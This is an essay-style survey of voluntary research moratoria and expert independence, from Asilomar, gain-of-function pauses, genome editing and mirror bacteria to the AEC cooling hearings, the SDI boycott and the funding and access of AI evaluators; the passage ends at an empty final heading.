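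The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began a moratorium on nuclear tests in late 1958, after a conference of experts from both blocs concluded that a monitoring network could detect most explosions. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium in September 1961 with a large series of tests, and the United States soon resumed testing. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

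Scientists contributed more to this result than to any earlier one. They found the strontium, explained it to parents and voters, and worked out how to detect violations. Public alarm gave leaders a reason to negotiate that neither the Franck Report nor the secret advice of 1949 could have given them. The timing is harder to credit to scientists, because Pauling's petition was five years old and had not prevented the tests of 1961 and 1962. Kennedy and Khrushchev had just come close to nuclear war, and Kennedy also hoped to slow the spread of the bomb to other countries.

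Governments were also unwilling to give up underground tests. Pauling had asked for an end to all tests, but Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections would be needed to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so they exempted underground tests from the ban. Weapons designers therefore lost little, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all underground. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

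## Voluntary moratoria in biology

In 1974, molecular biologists persuaded colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments for seven months. Atomic physicists had earlier asked one another for restraint, but managed at most to delay some publications. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the biologists' pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. People in other fields still cite it as a model, including the AI researchers who met in 2017 at Asilomar, the conference centre where the biologists had met in 1975, to draw up principles for their own work.

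A voluntary moratorium has five parts: a class of experiments defined clearly enough for researchers to know whether their own work is included, a body whose request they take seriously, an end date or length of time, a condition for resuming the work, and someone able to enforce the agreement. A funder can enforce it by withdrawing a grant, for instance, or a university by disciplining a member of staff. The police are rarely involved. Most of the moratoria that biologists have proposed lacked at least one of these five parts.

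### The letter of 1974

Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes, join the pieces and put the result into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to bacterial DNA in 1972. The group planned to put this DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. After another scientist raised concerns, Berg discussed them with colleagues and dropped the experiment.

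The following year Herbert Boyer told a conference about a much easier method, which worked with DNA from any two organisms. Scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee. By then, according to Time's *Doomsday*, researchers were requesting materials for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he recalled being "really shocked."

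In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria

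The committee did not ask for a halt to all recombinant DNA research, although later accounts often say it did. Biologists could still put other animal DNA into bacteria, for example, as long as they thought carefully about it first. The committee admitted that it had few data and was worried about potential rather than demonstrated harm.

The moratorium had no fixed end date and was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. But the committee also asked for an international meeting early the next year, which in practice limited how long the moratorium would last. The moratorium had no means of enforcement. The committee asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory group, but nobody had yet threatened to withdraw a grant.

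Many scientists protested, but both Grace and the National Library of Medicine report that everyone complied. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so these reports show only that no breach came to light. Compliance was fairly easy because the halt was short and few people could do the work. The eleven signatories were also giving something up themselves, and they included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method together. This gave the request an authority that the French physicists of 1939 had not seen in Szilard's plan.

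### Asilomar and the matching of containment to risk

About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar on the Californian coast in February 1975 to decide whether the moratorium should end. Alexander Capron, who was there, recalled in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) legal experts warning the scientists that if they did not take the lead, less well-informed people would step in. The scientists therefore had a selfish reason to be careful as well as a public-spirited one.

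Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead behind suitable barriers. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) sets out the central principle that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and describes four levels of containment.

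| Level | Intended for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Ordinary clinical laboratory practice, such as lab coats, no eating and prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms that are unlikely to be more harmful than the original or harder to treat | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that produces droplets |
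| Moderate | Organisms that might well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, filters, air pressure that draws air inwards, and weakened bacteria |
| High | Organisms whose effects could be severe | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, and thoroughly tested bacteria that cannot grow outside |

The conference's main technical idea was to use weakened bacteria. Biologists could breed strains that survive only in laboratory conditions, so any that escaped would die. Using these strains could justify doing an experiment in a less elaborate building. Experiments with DNA from mammals and birds needed moderate containment and weakened bacteria, because the DNA might contain hidden viruses that infect people. Most DNA from cold-blooded animals needed only low containment. The organisers still wanted scientists to defer a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous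 pathogens.

All of this depended on estimates that the organisers called "difficult and intuitive at first". They expected to start with strict rules and relax them as evidence came in. Not everyone thought even that much caution was necessary. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon changed his mind, and he and Cohen both voted against the conference statement.

### The American guidelines

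An NIH committee spent most of 1975 turning the Asilomar statement into detailed rules. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, later recalled that its members finally "succeeded in scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the chairman telephoned to tell him and was crestfallen to learn that he wanted a public hearing.

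NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976 without waiting for the environmental study that the law appeared to require, partly because the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists", in Fredrickson's words. This is probably the best evidence of how long voluntary restraint alone could have lasted. The informal arrangement held for seven months as a moratorium, then began to weaken during the sixteen months that scientists waited for official rules.

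The NIH guidelines provided the enforcement that had been missing. At first they bound only researchers with NIH money, but according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), other federal agencies soon required their grant holders to follow them, and most companies did so voluntarily. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research, some with heavy penalties. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and none became law.

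Some towns made their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned some of the research for a time and then regulated it by ordinance. The University of Kent workshop report *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) credits the ordinances with attracting the company Biogen, which wanted consistent rules. Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, so it's hard to know how much the rules contributed.

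Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revising within six months. The drafters had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could cause an epidemic. But NIH had included no procedure for changing the guidelines, so they barely changed for two and a half years. Fredrickson adds in his memoir that the restrictions made it harder to find out how dangerous the research was. NIH scientists did test the tumour-virus question directly, after the agency defeated a lawsuit intended to stop them. They found the altered bacteria far less infectious to mice than the virus itself.

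NIH then quickly relaxed its rules. A new version that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments and set out a procedure for further changes. In January 1980 NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with the usual laboratory strain, used in about 80 per cent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain. In April 1981 the NIH committee had discussed a proposal by Asilomar organiser David Baltimore and a colleague to make the rules voluntary. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

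The best-known breach came in 1980, long after the moratorium, when Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad without authorisation. NIH investigated, penalised his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed the research by two or three years at most.

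The dangers turned out to be close to non-existent, so the precautions were never really tested. Grace thinks they would have helped somewhat, though the weakened bacteria proved hardier than their designers believed. She is less sure that the participants could have stopped the field indefinitely if they had judged it too dangerous, because many wanted to continue their experiments and thought it wrong to constrain science.

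### What the organisers left out

Critics have complained since 1975 that the organisers of the Asilomar conference considered only laboratory accidents. The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), writes that they concentrated "on the means, not the ends". The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, cited by Grace, objected that they discussed mainly the experiments they wanted to do themselves and overlooked what companies or others might do with the technique. Hardly anyone at the meeting represented the public.

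Defenders of Asilomar reply that the narrow agenda made agreement possible. Scientists can test whether a bacterium survives outside the laboratory, but they cannot settle by experiment whether people should redesign their descendants. Even with this narrow agenda, the organisers doubted until the end that the conference would reach a consensus. Grace also mentions a later attempt to handle stem-cell research the same way, which apparently failed because the main disputes were not scientific.

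This is a good reason to postpone discussing ethics, but a weaker reason to leave out weapons and the public. The organisers could treat biological weapons as a largely settled matter because many states had signed a treaty against them in 1972. NIH's committee relied on that treaty again in 1982, when it decided not to add a ban on weapons work to the guidelines. But the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, was secretly running an enormous biological weapons programme. Excluding the public only postponed the argument, which resumed in town meetings, Congress and the courts and delayed the looser rules that scientists wanted.

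Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. The organisers invited about 300 people, including many young researchers, and added pathogens and weapons, AI, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms to the agenda. This time they did not agree on a common statement. Over the next three months participants drafted and endorsed 27 "entreaties", according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025). One condemns biological weapons, and another proposes ways to assess organisms before release. An entreaty needed endorsements from only 10 per cent of those attending, so it may reflect the views of only a minority.

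Some critics still thought the process was too closed. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement that challenged the democratic legitimacy of anything the meeting might propose. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public that the original conference suited its time because few people did the work then. Now that the tools are cheap and widespread, he finds it hard to imagine a meeting like that succeeding again.

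### Influenza and other dangerous pathogens

Biologists have called for several halts since Asilomar, and governments have imposed others.

| Case | Duration | Who could enforce it | Known breaches | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmissible H5N1 influenza, 2012 | A year, though planned as 60 days | Nobody formally | None | The researchers declared it over |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Three years and two months | Federal funders | None established, but disputes over what it covered | Case-by-case review replaced it |
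| US restrictions since 2025 | Continuing | Federal funders | None widely reported | A funding ban is due in November 2026 |
| Heritable human genome editing, since 2015 | Continuing | Governments, where the law allows | He Jiankui, 2018 | No agreed end |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Continuing | US federal funders, under the new policy | None; nobody can make one yet | No agreed end |

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to cause a human pandemic. Critics feared that a lab accident, or someone using the published results to do harm, might start a pandemic. American biosecurity advisers asked two journals to print the results without the details, and in January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka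 and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would pause such experiments for 60 days.

The researchers had specified which experiments would stop and for how long, but their only condition for resuming was that people have time to discuss the work. The discussion took a year. Meanwhile, the advisers changed their minds about the two papers, which were both published in full by June 2012. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared the pause over in countries whose governments had settled the rules, and American funders published their rules a month later. Researchers kept to the pause, but those who wanted to do the experiments had largely decided when it began and ended.

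The government imposed the next pause itself, after several accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. The White House halted funding for experiments likely to make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily. By NIH's count, the halt stopped 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions. It ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing proposals individually.

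Because a funder controlled the pause, compliance depended less on goodwill than on how the pause defined the research it covered. In 2016, for example, NIH decided that the pause did not cover coronavirus experiments it was supporting in Wuhan through the organisation EcoHealth Alliance, a decision critics still dispute.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research and to write a new policy, which they published in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that some research should not take place "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the policy can apply to any biological agent, not just a list of pathogens, if an experiment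 has a substantial risk of producing certain harmful outcomes. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that agencies are due to implement the policy in mid-November.

The penalties are therefore strong, but it is unclear which experiments the policy covers. A list tells researchers exactly what they may not do but misses dangers nobody has thought of. A rule about outcomes covers those dangers too, but researchers have to guess how officials will judge their work. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. The 40 projects that agencies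 suspended in 2025 remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

### Heritable genome editing

Changes to the DNA of an early embryo can pass to all later generations. When the gene-editing tool CRISPR made such changes much easier, Berg, Baltimore and other scientists wrote in *Science* in March 2015 that they strongly discouraged any attempt to produce edited babies. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington called it irresponsible to proceed until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use.

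The organisers had avoided the word "moratorium", and they had not created a complete one. It was clear which experiments were restricted, because researchers could still edit embryos in the laboratory as long as they did not start a pregnancy. But there was no time limit, and nobody had explained how to measure a broad societal consensus or who would announce it. Enforcement depended on each country's laws.

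In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make the girls resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none raised a public alarm. Chinese rules forbade what he did but carried no criminal penalty, so in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime.

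After He's announcement, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed a moratorium in *Nature*. All nations would forbid the procedure for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each could allow particular uses if it gave public notice, explained its reasons and had broad support at home. Of the two leading figures of Asilomar, Berg signed the proposal, but Baltimore thought hard rules were a poor idea in such a fast-moving field. The supporters had the better argument at least on the need for rules, because He had just ignored a carefully worded statement that set none.

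Governments never jointly adopted the proposal, but many already had their own laws. In 2020 the ethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing. In May 2025 three gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium, and later that year American start-ups announced that they were working towards editing embryos. The informal halt has lasted eleven years with one known offender, which is a fairly good record. It's hard to say how much the scientists' appeals contributed, because the procedure is still unsafe and is illegal in many countries.

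### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists already make some reversed molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules and be able to reproduce. Immune systems and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria both recognise molecules by shape, so a mirror bacterium might escape both and spread unchecked.

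In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the dangers of mirror organisms in *Science* and published a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had regarded creating such organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds when they studied the evidence. The group concluded that nobody should make mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Evans et al. (2025), in *Decision Points*, contrast this unequivocal wording with earlier calls for moratoria.

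The scientists had named the activity and set a condition, but the halt has no end date and at first had no enforcement. Their condition is much harder to meet than Berg's was. The Asilomar participants could start with strict rules and learn from contained experiments. A mirror bacterium might be impossible to contain once it escaped, so the safest experiments are those that stop short of making one. Researchers at the think tank RAND argue for this reason that adjusting the rules as the science develops would offer little protection, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*.

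The danger remains theoretical. A mirror bacterium would find fewer usable nutrients, and British government advisers have noted that its reversed molecules might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells (kz24.news, *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, 2026, in Russian). But people who disagree about other research accept the warning. Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who have defended gain-of-function experiments, concluded in June 2026 that making mirror organisms fails their test for acceptable risk. Wain-Hobson's *More tedium to call out* (2026) attacks their views on influenza at length but accepts this conclusion.

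Researchers have since discussed mirror life at the 2025 Asilomar meeting and at conferences in Paris, Manchester and, in September 2026, Singapore. Slides presented to the National Academies (2025), which advise the US government on science, also list a workshop held by the Academies. The most concrete step has come from the US government, as a funder of research. According to Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, a footnote in the new policy extends its ban to the creation of mirror organisms. Three days after the policy's release, RAND's Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet articulated policy responses, which seems to overlook the footnote. But the government can use the policy only to withhold federal money, so a private laboratory could lawfully continue.

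Nobody has broken the moratorium so far, but most researchers are giving up something they could not do anyway, since a mirror bacterium is still 10 to 30 years away according to the slides. Some laboratories have nevertheless said they want to build a mirror cell, and the RAND researchers advise the United States to seek an agreement, starting with China, before anyone can build one.

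## What makes an expert community independent

An expert community is independent when its members are able to judge a technology and their pay, careers and access do not depend on that technology going ahead. The biologists who warned against mirror bacteria could do so without risking their salaries, because nobody was selling mirror bacteria. Many other warnings come from people whose employers make the thing they are worried about.

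An expert's independence depends on four things: who pays them and whether the money would stop if the technology did, who controls their next job, whether they can see the evidence, and whether anyone else must approve what they publish. Access to evidence is insecure if someone with a stake in the result can withdraw it. A company engineer has excellent access but may have none of the other three, whereas a tenured professor with a charitable grant may lack only access.

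### Epistemic communities and arms control

Independent experts still need a way to influence governments. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, describes one kind of influential group, the epistemic community, as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and a claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether claims are valid, and a practical policy aim. Governments tend to consult such people when uncertainty, often after a shock, leaves them unable to work out where their own interests lie.

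Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from lobbies by how they respond to evidence. He argues that if findings undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on. In a dispute over whaling, for example, he counts the whale biologists as an epistemic community, the industry's managers as an economic interest group and the environmentalists as a lobbying coalition. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because the evidence is seldom clear enough to force anyone to withdraw.

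An advisory board is different again, because someone appoints it and may also control who hears its advice. Haas's definition does not include who pays the experts. He expects their shared beliefs to outweigh career pressures, and thinks they gain influence by getting government posts.

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credits an American epistemic community with a key role in creating nuclear arms control. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders relied on theories and abstract models of how one might begin. The experts argued that each side was safer if both could retaliate after an attack, and that one side's missile defences would threaten that balance and encourage the other to build more missiles. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

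Many of these experts advised the White House or worked at RAND, which did much of its research for the US Air Force. Their incomes and careers were not very independent of the government, and most wanted to manage nuclear weapons rather than abolish them. Their closeness to the government probably helped them persuade it.

### The Pugwash conferences

The Pugwash conferences were one way these ideas reached Moscow. They are named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in July 1957. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, ran the organisation for many years. Participants came as individuals and talked in private, so they could try out ideas that no government had approved. At a meeting in India in 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defences. The Soviet participants were not convinced at first.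 Their government signed the treaty eight years later, but the cost of missile defences and doubts that they would work were also good reasons to sign.

Soviet scientists needed the state's permission to attend and rarely contradicted its positions in public. They were still useful participants because some could relay arguments to officials at home. Their access to government mattered more than their freedom to publish when the aim was to keep rival states in contact.

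### The core cooling hearings

In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated American nuclear power stations. Each reactor had an emergency cooling system to flood the core if a pipe broke and the normal cooling water escaped. In late 1970 the AEC tested a small model of such a system in Idaho, and steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe. The result contradicted engineers' computer predictions that real systems would work, though the model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that they would fail.

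According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, the AEC tried to keep these results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim safety criteria for emergency cooling. The main challenge came from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969. Its chief technical expert was Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist with inherited wealth, and its main questioner was Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties. They didn't depend on the nuclear industry for their income or careers and could publish what they liked, but they had little inside knowledge.

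*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), a republished account from the 1970s, describes how the critics got their information. The civilian reactor programme was unclassified, so the group could collect technical reports. In November 1971 Ford, Kendall and a colleague visited Oak Ridge National Laboratory and found that the AEC's own safety researchers shared many of their doubts. The account clearly favours the critics, but it quotes the hearing record at length, and the official history agrees that the AEC's experts were divided.

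Public hearings began in January 1972 and took up 135 days. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, with the Union of Concerned Scientists as the coalition's technical adviser. The hearing board consisted of AEC employees. The AEC refused to let the citizens' groups subpoena witnesses or documents, but it released many internal memos when the groups threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

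One memo showed that Morris Rosen, head of an AEC branch that assessed reactor systems, and his deputy had objected to the criteria before they came out. They thought nobody could predict the performance of emergency cooling well enough to provide a clear basis for licensing. P. L. Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, submitted bland written testimony but criticised the criteria sharply under questioning. He then read out the names of 28 colleagues who he said shared his concerns. The AEC had stopped funding his experiments on fuel rods soon after they produced troubling results.

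These insiders had the access that Ford and Kendall lacked, but much less control over their careers and publications. Rosen lost his post as the hearings began and moved to an advisory position. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the AEC's contractor in Idaho, testified that his laboratory had been made to cut nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Haire later lost his post too, though officials denied it was a reprisal. Kendall told the hearing that such experts knew enough but were "not heard", and that outsiders could speak more freely.

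The AEC also had a standing panel of outside specialists, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had been urging more safety research since 1966. In its letter *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), the committee insisted that the public receive its advice only in written consensus reports. The AEC kept the committee's members out of the hearings and withheld its review of the criteria. So although the committee had expertise and access, its private disagreements did little to inform the public debate.

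In autumn 1972, with the hearings still under way, the AEC told its local licensing boards to disregard the cooling question and proceed with seventeen new plants. The final rule of December 1973 made small but important changes to the criteria. The critics had more effect on the AEC itself. In 1973 a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took control of conventional reactor safety research away from Milton Shaw, an official who soon resigned.

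Larger tests from the late 1970s suggested that the cooling systems worked better than either the critics or the rules had assumed, and in 1988 the regulator allowed more realistic calculations. Both sides at the hearings had concentrated on breaks in large pipes, whereas the accident at Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve. The critics' independence had allowed them to expose weak evidence, but it did not enable them to predict which kind of accident would happen.

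### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

Daniel Ford testified that the AEC's two roles divided its staff's loyalties. Congress separated the roles in the Energy Reorganization Act, which President Gerald Ford signed on 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate energy research agency began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

The hearings were only one cause of the split. According to the official history, both the industry and opponents of nuclear power pressed for it. After the oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked for a new agency partly because he hoped it would license plants faster. The new regulator's staff had safer careers because they no longer answered to officials who also had to promote reactors. But the split did not by itself give outside experts more access, and the industry still knew its own plants better than anyone else,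 including the regulator.

### Refusing Star Wars money

In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles, which critics called Star Wars. Two years later its managers began recruiting university scientists, received about three thousand inquiries and publicised the response as overwhelming. Physicists who opposed the programme responded with a pledge not to seek or accept its money. In the pledge, which the American Physical Society has reproduced, they argued that individual researchers who took part would lend their universities' names to a programme "of dubious scientific validity".

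By May 1986 about 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that they included 57 per cent of the faculty at the country's top 20 physics departments. Signatures alone can mislead, since people who disagree may stay silent. The Union of Concerned Scientists therefore paid for a telephone poll of 549 physicists chosen at random, and Physics Today (1986) reported that they opposed SDI by nearly two to one. The sponsor was hardly neutral, but the random sample makes the poll better evidence than the pledge.

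The signatories protected their independence by giving up income. Some lost less than others, because they could find other grants or worked on subjects that SDI would probably never have funded, but the loss could be serious for young experimental physicists. "That's where the money is these days," the assistant professor Peter Meyers said in *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*. Scientists at industrial and government laboratories, who could less easily refuse their employers' contracts, circulated a separate letter to Congress. Physics Today describes the letter as expressing doubt, which was milder than the pledge's description of SDI as "deeply misguided and dangerous".

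Ruina, who had argued against missile defences at Pugwash, was also deeply worried by SDI. But in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he urged extreme caution about restricting university research or putting pressure on colleagues. His objection is strongest for junior researchers, who might depend on senior signatories for their next job, so a boycott can free scientists from a funder but make them more dependent on their departments.

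The boycott did not stop the programme, which continued until 1993, and scientists who refused the money gave up a chance to see the work from inside. The American Physical Society instead convened a panel that received classified briefings. Its 1987 report on laser and particle-beam weapons questioned several of the programme's fundamental assumptions, according to Gwynne's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*. The panel had better access than most of the boycotters, but officials reviewed its text for secrets, which delayed publication by months. Congress repeatedly gave SDI less money than Reagan requested, though the cost alone was a reason to do so.

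### Who pays AI experts and what they can see

Most of the people who build frontier AI models work for the companies that sell them. Stanford's AI Index attributed nearly 90 per cent of notable models released in 2024 to industry. A 2023 study in *Science* by Nur Ahmed and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Both figures are a little old, and neither covers safety specialists separately.

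| Group | Main source of income | What they can usually see | Who can restrict what they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of frontier developers | The developer | Unreleased models, training methods and internal incidents, depending on their job | Their employer |
| Outside evaluators with a contract | Donors, governments or clients, including developers | Some unreleased models, for an agreed purpose and period | The developer, through the contract |
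| Government AI institutes | Taxpayers | Some unreleased models, mostly by voluntary agreement | Developers and their own governments |
| Academics and non-profit researchers without a contract | Universities, foundations, public grants and sometimes developers | Released products, published weights and papers | Almost nobody |

People in all four groups may hope to work for a developer one day, so earning their income elsewhere doesn't guarantee their independence. Charitable money isn't always entirely separate from developers either. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the most important donors to AI safety research, were also early investors in Anthropic, a frontier developer. A researcher can therefore avoid company money and still depend on someone with a stake in a company. This doesn't show that either donor influenced any finding, and both were funding such research before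 Anthropic existed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and products. Developers who allow more access usually do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether its results are published. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, disclosed in 2025 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5. METR does not charge developers for such evaluations, so its income was independent, but it still depended on OpenAI for access and for permission to publish.

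*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, none of whom lists a frontier developer as an employer, which shows that a sizeable body of outside expertise exists. Some work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could benefit from more auditing. Their evidence about restricted access is useful, but readers should allow for that interest when judging their proposals.

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing AI has to an official scientific assessment. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer science professor in Montreal, chairs it. About a hundred experts contributed to its first full edition in January 2025, and a second edition followed in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisory panel, but the writers decide what the report says. They have more editorial freedom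 than the UN's climate panel, whose summaries for policymakers need line-by-line approval from governments. The AI report only reviews existing evidence, however. It recommends no policies, and its writers cannot demand a company's records.

### The dilemma, premise by premise

The worry about AI expertise can be set out as an argument:

1. To judge how dangerous a frontier model is, experts need information that developers do not publish.
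2. Developers share this information mainly with their own staff, and with a few outsiders on terms that the developers choose.
3. People who receive it therefore depend on developers for their pay, their career or continued access.
4. This dependence makes them less likely to say publicly that a model should not go ahead.
5. People who do not depend on developers lack the information.

If all five premises are true, those who know most are not free to speak, and those who are free know too little.

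The first premise is too strong. Working from reports that were not secret, Kendall's group found serious weaknesses in the AEC's case. Outside researchers can likewise show that a safeguard in a released AI product fails, and a single clear failure may be enough to refute a company's claim. Showing that a model is safe is much harder without seeing its training, its internal uses and the incidents it has caused. The dilemma therefore affects outsiders more when they try to confirm that a system is safe than when they criticise it.

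The second and third premises describe contracts and company policies, which governments could change. The fourth describes a tendency that has exceptions. Rosen criticised his employer's policy, and some AI company employees have spoken publicly about risks, including in an open letter in 2026. Rittenhouse was far more candid under questioning than on paper, which suggests that the setting also affects how openly experts speak.

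### Interested insiders and inexpert outsiders

Developers' warnings may serve their own businesses. In Tribe's *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (2026), Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, suggests being somewhat sceptical of technology leaders who warn of extinction. He thinks they may be trying to market their products, make money and keep out competitors. He does not dismiss the danger and would welcome a global agreement to slow AI development.

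A warning can be right even when it benefits the person who gives it. The cooling tests did fail, and the failure also helped the AEC's research division, one of whose officials told Congress that with better results "we might not have been allowed to come up here asking for money". When a company issues a warning, it helps to ask what the company would lose by issuing it and whether people with no stake in the company agree. A developer that delays its own product gives stronger evidence of concern than one that asks for rules only large firms can afford to meet.

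Outside critics face the opposite charge, that they do not understand the technology. This was partly true of the Union of Concerned Scientists. Kendall later admitted that he was unsure of basic differences between the two main types of American reactor when the group published its first report. A member of the hearing board called Ford an "instant expert". But Oak Ridge's associate director confirmed that Kendall was using the laboratory's data properly, within the limits of its accuracy, and Kendall then withstood nearly two weeks of cross-examination.

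The critics went further than many of the experts they relied on. Ford and Kendall argued that the AEC had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors at all, while scientists in the AEC's laboratories shared some of their reservations but used less alarming language. Outsiders who can find a flaw in a safety argument may be less able to judge how much it matters. The charge that they are incompetent is therefore stronger when they make a sweeping recommendation than when they make a specific technical criticism.

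### Ways out of the dilemma

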